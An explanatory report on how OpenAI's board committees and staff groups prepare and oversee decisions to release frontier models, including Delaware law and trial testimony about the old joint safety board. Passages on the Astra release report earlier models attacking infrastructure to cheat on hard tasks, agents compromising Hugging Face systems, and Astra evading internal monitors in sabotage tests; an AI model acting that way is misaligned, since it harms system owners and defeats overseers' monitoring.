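# How company boards use committees to prepare decisions on releasing frontier AI models

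## How a board decides through its committees

A board committee is a small group of company directors to whom the full board gives a defined task or part of its power. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, use such committees to examine decisions to release new models. A release may be to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. Most of the work behind a release decision is preparation, in which staff gather and test the evidence, set out the options and write the recommendation that the decision is based on.

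Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's board manages the business or directs those who do. In practice, executives and their staff run the company from day to day, while the board sets priorities, oversees risk and can replace the chief executive. Directors who hold no executive job work part-time. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) describes the result as a principal-agent problem. The directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but they depend on the executives they oversee for information, and those executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear.

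A board has authority over all of a company's business, so any release decision can in principle reach it. Boards leave most product launches to managers, but a frontier model warrants more of directors' time because of the harm it might do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is a frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether it may develop a model further or release it.

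OpenAI's directors also have a duty specific to their company. OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, judges the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Under that duty, directors may not treat the revenue lost through a delay as a reason to release a model.

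### The steps of a release decision

OpenAI's framework describes the full sequence of steps from the first test to board review. The September 2026 release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows several of them in practice.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests of the model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They decide beforehand which scores would indicate a dangerous level of capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens an unprecedented route. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG either decides whether the model has crossed a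 threshold or asks for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory.

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Specialists then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

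A model above a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. For each way severe harm could occur, the report lists the matching safeguards and the evidence that they work. It also estimates the remaining risk and notes any limits of the information. The evidence on Astra included a test in which it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

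That same summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided this preparatory work, previously done by its Preparedness team, among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety.

The SAG reads both reports and then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, which limits how independent they can be expected to be.

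Accepting remaining risk can mean releasing a model with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on Astra's release day, 3 September, that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to do so during sabotage tasks. OpenAI released the model with additional monitoring and continued to study the problem.

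Directors come last in the process. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees how the process works, can review decisions and can demand reports from Leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework sets no date for either step, so a launch can go ahead before the committee or the board has voted on it. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the release-day overview names the person who made the decision or mentions the SAG, the SSC or the board.

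The release came 27 days after the announcement of 7 August. A board that meets once a quarter might have had no scheduled meeting in that time, which is much of the practical reason for having a small committee that can meet at short notice.

OpenAI expected to revise its 2025 framework before any model reached the Critical level, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that it was preparing a revision. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use, and another when it moves from there to outside users. It says staff "may" take their conclusions to the SAG, with the SSC overseeing them, but doesn't specify which conclusions the SAG has to see.

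### Four kinds of mandate

What a committee can do to a release depends on its mandate, and there are four common kinds:

- To advise. An advisory committee recommends and someone else decides. Example: OpenAI's SAG, whose recommendations the chief executive may reject.
- To approve beforehand. The proposal cannot go ahead until the committee agrees. Example: a committee of independent directors with authority to negotiate and reject a deal between the company and its controlling shareholder.
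- To hold. The committee can delay or stop a release but does not have to approve every one. Example: OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a launch although launches do not wait for its vote.
- To decide in the board's name. The committee uses the board's own power, within stated limits. Example: an executive committee that acts first and then sends its resolutions to the full board, which can overrule it, as the commercial guide *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations* describes.

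If a committee must approve a release beforehand, its absence or indecision blocks the release, so executives have a strong reason to get it the evidence quickly. If the committee only has the power to hold a release, the release proceeds unless the committee intervenes. A hold power takes less time per release, but it depends far more on information about problems reaching the directors early enough for them to act.

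The Delaware Code protects a deal with a controlling shareholder from certain lawsuits if a committee approves or recommends it beforehand, in good faith and without gross negligence. The committee must know the material facts and have at least two members, all of whom the board has found to be disinterested. The board must also have expressly given the committee the power to reject the deal. These conditions do not apply to the release of an AI model, but they show what lawmakers thought a committee needed before its consent should be given much weight.

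### Approval and ratification

Approval formally authorises a release before it happens. Ratification is the full board's confirmation of a decision that a committee or an executive has already taken. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers boards, does not require the full board to ratify what a committee does within its authority. A company that wants ratification has to write it into its bylaws or the resolution that sets up the committee.

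The changes a board can still make at ratification depend on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, directors can order its withdrawal, restrict who may use it or insist on stronger safeguards. Astra's launch left room for such changes because OpenAI first gave its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone may have copied them. Schuett points out that a developer cannot take back a model released this way. A board that refuses to ratify such a release can affect only later versions, and in either case it cannot undo harm that users have already caused.

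The evidence can change after a release too. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, on 3 September. Six days later it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. Ratification is a second examination of the release only if the board considers such new evidence. If it votes on the original papers, it repeats the first decision with fewer options left.

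### The default rules in Delaware

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, a committee may consist of a single director and may exercise all the board's powers in managing the business, to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws provide. But in companies incorporated since July 1996, a committee may not adopt, amend or repeal bylaws, and it may not approve, or recommend to shareholders, a matter that the corporation law requires shareholders to vote on, apart from the election or removal of directors. Older companies have a longer list of exceptions, including mergers and the sale of substantially all assets, unless their boards opt into the newer rule. Releasing a model falls under none of these exceptions, so a board can delegate the whole decision to a committee, which can delegate it to a subcommittee unless the company's governing documents forbid this.

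Only directors can sit on a committee of this kind, so a staff group such as the SAG has no board power under section 141, however influential it is. An executive's power to release a model comes instead from the bylaws or a board resolution, which define the duties of the company's officers. This authority is also delegated, and the board can narrow it.

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must be present for a vote to count. By default, a board's quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a committee's is a majority of the directors currently serving on it. Companies can lower either figure, but never below one third. A decision needs a majority vote of those present, unless the company's rules require more. On a board of nine, the default quorum is five, so three votes can carry a decision. The certificate of incorporation, a company's founding document, may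 give some directors more votes than others, and those extra votes normally apply in committees too. Nonstock corporations, a form that nonprofits use, may set a quorum below one third and depart from the section's other rules.

A board or committee can also act without meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically. One member can prevent this by declining to sign, whereas in a meeting the majority would prevail. Members may sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, at a set time or upon a given event, and may revoke it until then. A committee could thus approve a release in advance, with its consent taking effect once a final test is complete. In urgent cases, members can also meet by telephone, and they count as present if they can all hear one another.

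Directors do not have to repeat the tests. Section 141 fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence and the company chose them with reasonable care. A full board may therefore base its vote on its committee's report, and the committee may base its own on the work of staff. This allows them to divide the work, but an early error can pass through several votes without anyone looking at the original results. A director who knows that a report is wrong cannot claim to have relied on it in good faith, and directors have a separate duty to monitor safety.

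### The three lines

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who take risks by building and selling the product, which at an AI developer means the research and product teams. The second line is risk specialists who support the first line, monitor it and challenge its judgement. The third line is internal auditors, who are independent of management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, on whether the other two lines do their work well. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that account. When he wrote, he could find no public evidence that frontier developers had an internal audit function. Without one, directors who want to check the executives'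 account need another source, such as an outside evaluator or employees willing to speak to them.

### The chair and the flow of information

A chair's powers come from the company's bylaws, its committee charters and ordinary practice, since Section 141 gives the chair no special powers. Most of them concern procedure. The chair normally sets the agenda, and so determines whether a release is presented for decision or only for information. The chair also decides which papers members receive and how long they have to read them, and can ask for the staff's original findings along with the executives' summary. The chair can call a meeting, allot time to each item and propose postponing a vote. The chair can also invite the people who ran the tests, bring in an outside expert, or ask executives to leave while the directors talk.

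By default, a board committee chair's vote counts the same as any other director's. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can make any final decision the group needs. But the chief executive appoints that chair, whereas a board committee's chair answers to fellow directors.

Readers can compare companies' arrangements by asking who prepares the evidence and the recommendation, who decides, who can stop a release and until when, and who informs the board. The last question needs a separate answer because the executives who made a decision often also write the account of it that directors read.

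## The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a body below OpenAI's board of directors, reviewed the company's new models before release. OpenAI ran the DSB jointly with Microsoft, which had invested in the company and supplied its computing power. The directors depended heavily on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell them what the DSB had approved. Disputes over three of the DSB's reviews contributed to their decision to dismiss him in November 2023.

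### How the joint board worked

Microsoft described the joint Deployment Safety Board in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, before any regulation required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Staff prepared detailed papers for each review, using Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The papers recorded how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. By the time of the update, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process. Microsoft also ran its own later review, which tested the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add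 further safeguards.

Microsoft's description of the DSB names no members and gives no quorum or voting rule, though it names the co-chairs of Microsoft's separate Responsible AI Council, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The description calls the DSB's work a "review" and does not say that the DSB could block a release. The evidence that a release needed the DSB's approval comes from former directors' testimony and press reports.

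The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, not a committee of OpenAI's board. Microsoft described it without mentioning any duty to report to OpenAI's directors.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the outcome of the reviews. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing by lawyers suing both companies. According to the filing, a March 2021 agreement between the companies gave Microsoft the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement's term, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to place up to ten employees at OpenAI.

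### Musk v. Altman

That lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, produced much of the public evidence about the DSB. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

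On 18 May, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the judge dismissed the claims as too late, the court did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether OpenAI had skipped safety reviews. She had also told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

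The former directors and employees who described the disputes testified under oath, and lawyers for both sides could question them. This makes their accounts stronger evidence than anonymous reports, but they are not findings of the court. Two of the most important witnesses, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them, before the companies' joint safety board (DSB) had reviewed the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) attributes this account to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, which would mean that people there knew of the plan beforehand.

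The directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer. But Altman did not tell them that Microsoft had tested it in India without the DSB's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that he had failed to disclose the test. It is less clear how and when the directors found out.

In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been publicly testing its chatbot, under the name "Sidney", the previous November. The chatbot had already shown problems like those that later led Microsoft to limit conversations to five turns. A director could have learned of the test from the article, but would still have had to ask whether the DSB had reviewed the model first.

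Microsoft's 2023 update lists GPT-4 among the models the DSB had reviewed and describes extensive testing before Bing's limited preview, but neither passage mentions the India test. The update and the press reports can both be right if the DSB reviewed GPT-4 after the test had begun. Windows Central later reported that OpenAI's lead counsel had rejected "the allegations", but its summary does not make clear which ones. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog by The Verge (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), reports that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses at the trial to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

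Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and joined a team preparing for AGI, testified for Musk's side about the India test. She thought the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because more powerful models would need "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). On this view, the review was still needed even though the outcome was harmless, because a review is meant to establish the risk before people use the model.

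Campbell's testimony is better evidence of how safety staff saw the process than of what the board knew, because she was neither a director nor an executive. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

### The GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), citing posts by Farrow, reports that she found out by asking for the documentation, which showed that the most controversial features lacked approval.

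In her deposition, McCauley agreed that Altman's statement about the three enhancements was a factor in his dismissal. Her testimony supports the report that he made the statement, but it doesn't show whether he knew it was wrong. He could have misunderstood the DSB's decision or passed on a colleague's mistake. In either case, the directors would have believed that all three features had passed a safety review if Toner had not asked for the papers.

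### The disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo

The third dispute was about whether a model needed a review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model did not need a safety board review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, based on The New Yorker's reporting.

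Asked about Altman's misrepresentation of the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". She treated this and the India test as separate incidents. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) appears to confuse the two, because it places the legal department's supposed advice before a launch in India.

Microsoft's published description of the DSB's rules does not specify whether an updated version of a model already reviewed counted as a new one, so OpenAI's staff could have disagreed about that in good faith. The accusation against Altman was specifically that he misreported what the company's lawyers had advised.

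Murati's answer about the lawyers also does not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went without a review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that it did, and asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, to assume so. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that, on that assumption, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

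Altman answered the wider charge of dishonesty in general terms. According to KTVU, he testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", and that there had been a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion.

### What the directors could check for themselves

A body such as the DSB can spare directors from examining every release, but only if they can check for themselves whether it gave its approval. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman's word, although he ran the company whose releases the DSB was reviewing. If his account was wrong, deliberately or not, they could believe that the DSB had approved a release when it had not.

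Asking for the DSB's papers worked for the GPT-4 features because Toner knew there was a decision to ask about. The same request might not have uncovered the India test, because the DSB had not reviewed it. To find it, the directors would have needed a list of all tests and releases, including Microsoft's, to compare with the DSB's decisions. On GPT-4 Turbo, they could have asked the company's lawyers directly.

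Toner's testimony suggests that the directors often lacked such information. She said she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board with its oversight. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis has four children with Musk, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

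Even a genuine approval had limits. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test their safety, and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. To judge the quality of a review, directors therefore needed technical expertise as well as the paperwork. They had considered adding an AI safety specialist to their own board but could not agree on one. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed candidates with more of a commercial start-up background.

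Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what they are told, which would have helped a director who accepted Altman's first assurance about the GPT-4 features. After Toner found a discrepancy in the records, the directors had less reason to accept Altman's later assurances without checking them.

### The dismissal in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed that six incidents listed by a lawyer had contributed to the decision. Three concerned the DSB: the India test, the claim about the three enhancements and the claim about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. A fourth was Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. The other two were his delays in adding a safety expert to the board and his alleged misrepresentation of McCauley's views on whether Toner should leave it.

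These answers show that the disputes mattered, but not how much each one mattered. Toner testified that the process began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and fellow director, approached her with serious concerns about Altman. She said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", not on any single event. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that another account given in court put more weight on Altman's lack of candour about his interests in an OpenAI start-up fund.

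The DSB disputes were thus part of a case about whether the directors could trust Altman's information. They did not establish that he had released a dangerous model. Toner acknowledged that neither Altman nor Brockman could give his side before the decision, which was a serious gap in the board's own process. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He returned as chief executive within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

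### Whether the joint board still exists

It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) says that its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee (announced in May 2024) oversee releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not provide for a joint vote with Microsoft either.

This suggests that the DSB no longer has a central role in OpenAI's release decisions, but the companies may not have abolished it. They could still hold joint reviews under their commercial agreements, and Microsoft said in 2023 that it expected the process to "evolve over time".

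## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its powers and its place in the company

In May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). At first the committee advised the board, and Altman was a member. It is now a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can stop a release. Some of its powers are set out in agreements with two state attorneys general, and others in documents that OpenAI has not published.

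### From advice to oversight

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May with four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Five employees also sat on it: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee made recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

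The committee could only advise while it had employees as members, because Delaware law lets a board delegate its powers only to committees made up entirely of directors. The employees brought technical knowledge, but they also ran much of the work under review. An employee with doubts about a safeguard would have had to raise them in front of Altman.

OpenAI published *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) on 16 September, after the review. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of what OpenAI now called an independent oversight committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on the committee, while Altman and the employees left it.

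Company leaders were to brief the new committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself. The board had defined the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September, which might settle the point, but OpenAI has not published it.

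### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring placed its business in a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. OpenAI signed its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October, and the Delaware Department of Justice published similar conditions the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Six of the terms affect model releases.

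Under the agreements, the SSC can order extra safeguards for a model or stop its release altogether. It can do so even if the model's risk falls within the thresholds for release in OpenAI's own framework. This clause does not mention the full board, which suggests that the committee can act alone.

The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. The right must match the practice before the restructuring. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, but OpenAI does not have to publish them.

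On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. California's version of this rule also covers everything SSC members do as members of the committee. The rule is part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under company law as well as through the agreements.

The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the PBC. The chair can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, without a vote, and receives the information that PBC directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This access would have helped with some, but not all, of the problems of 2023. If executives don't tell the PBC's directors about a test, the chair won't learn about it through the right to the same information.

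OpenAI's public benefit corporation must give the OpenAI Foundation the services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, including access to research, models and employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This requirement does not reserve any of the support for the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee depends on the Foundation to ask for it.

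Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the SSC's chair must serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training.

California can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority, but the clause does not require it to get permission. However, removing the SSC's power to halt releases would conflict with the promise that the SSC "will continue to have" it. The agreement provides for the attorney general's office to meet regularly with senior PBC staff and with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but not with the SSC.

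### The staff process beneath the committee

The Preparedness Framework governs the steps before any decision by the SSC. Staff write reports, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes a decision, which the board can reverse.

The SAG dates from the framework's beta version, according to the summary under *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Its members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI's leaders can renew. It approves the threat models, accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model. OpenAI had a dispute of this kind over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. The framework now covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, as well as major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model,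 such as publishing its weights.

When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the possible harm, the evidence for the safeguards and the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The SAG tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it would normally propose an extra safeguard rather than a long delay.

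The framework gives employees a limited check on this process. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, excluding highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. None of these provisions requires automatic reports to the Safety and Security Committee, although OpenAI's 2024 promise to brief the committee on major releases still partly makes up for this.

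The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, six months before the agreements, and no longer matches OpenAI's structure. It refers to a single board, which leaves unclear whether the Foundation's directors or the PBC's can reverse a decision. It also does not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. In 2024, OpenAI said the SSC would approve an integrated framework with success criteria for launches, but under the Preparedness Framework, proposed changes to it go to the SAG and then to the company's leaders.

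### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats much of the earlier framework. Staff still test models before release, and OpenAI may not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The highest risk levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely follow the older "Critical" thresholds. The two documents differ on several other points:

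| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Kinds of risk | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological risks, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |
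| Models | External releases, significant internal agents and some models in development | External releases, and internal use in some cases |
| Role of the SAG | Assesses capabilities and safeguards, then recommends a decision | Advises on the written justification for accepting a risk |
| Highest risk level | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit rule for stopping development |
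| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it where it considers it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. That description is fair about stopping development and the role of the SAG, but less fair about outside testing, because the older promise already depended on OpenAI's own judgement and the new framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk.

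The commitments missing from the new framework also remain in force as company policy. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the new framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. California can fine a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under state law, and OpenAI has designated the new document as that framework. But a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework does not have the same legal backing.

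The OpenAI document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides. It adds a role for the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the document go to those directors and to the SSC "for oversight", but it does not mention a vote on them.

OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a new version of either document since. The existing framework sets no standards for a Critical model and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra, its first Critical model, in September. The company had described stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption in separate announcements, and it could argue that these measures amounted to the missing standards.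 Not For Private Gain regards them as improvised. Either way, the SSC had no published Critical standard to judge the release against.

### Hold power or approval

The committee can halt a release, but the agreement's phrase "an effective approval right" suggests that a release may need its consent first. The phrase could mean that the PBC needs the committee's consent for every release that raises a safety issue. It could also mean only that executives have to satisfy a committee that could stop them.

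Accounts of the committee's practice also differ on how much control it has over releases. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most important roles*, reports that Kolter told the Associated Press the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which describes a power to hold releases. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, however, he testified that the committee's requests for more data before its "final review" had delayed models, which suggests that at least some releases wait for that review. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes further and gives the committee the final decision on releases such as Astra. But the Preparedness Framework assigns "all final decisions" to the company's leaders.

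On paper, the committee has both the power to hold a release and the right to approve one, but only the hold power has a clear public definition. The difference would matter most if the committee were divided or short of time, because only an approval right would make the release wait for its decision.

Several unpublished documents and rules would help to answer the question:

- The written consent of September 2024, which defines the committee's authority.
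- The contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which should show what needs approval and at what stage.
- OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security", which determines how far both the approval right and the mission-only rule extend.
- The committee's quorum and voting rules. Under Delaware's defaults, three members of a five-person committee could meet and two could carry a vote, but a nonprofit can set different rules.

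The agreement on staff and resources is also unpublished. It would show whether the committee can call on its own analysts or has to rely on the people whose work it reviews.

### Directors who sit on both boards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the Foundation's board, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September. He is an alignment researcher who, while at OpenAI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a central method for training language models. If the other members have stayed, the SSC now has five members, three of whom (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are also PBC directors.

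The overlap lets directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about its plans early, without waiting for one board to inform the other. On safety and security, the mission-only rule also gives them the same legal duty in both roles, so a director who votes to halt a dangerous model does not breach a duty to the PBC's shareholders.

The conflict arises over what counts as a safety issue. Directors are allowed to weigh the revenue lost to a delay if they treat a launch date as a commercial matter, but not if they treat it as a safety matter. Nine people sit on both boards, so they can make that choice at the PBC and then review it at the Foundation. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors, since most of the people voting on a removal would hold PBC seats themselves.

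Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) identifies shareholders as another source of pressure. They can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of that board in any twelve months, so a director who often opposed releases might lose their seat. Kolter does not sit on the PBC board, which makes his position more secure than those of his colleagues who serve on both boards.

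Christiano's appointment may satisfy the requirement for a second separate director. He describes his post as a seat on the nonprofit board, and Delaware's condition requires two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's wording is less clear because it refers to a "current" Foundation director. If that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not qualify.

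Business ties add to the concern about independence. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a service that is a major OpenAI customer. The agreements require most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides which directors qualify.

### The case for the design and the case against it

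OpenAI holds that the people who build the models should do the daily safety work, overseen by a committee that does not include the chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The Preparedness Framework adds that OpenAI releases models more often than it used to, so it needs evaluations that can keep up. On this view, a vote by part-time directors on every update would take time and add little.

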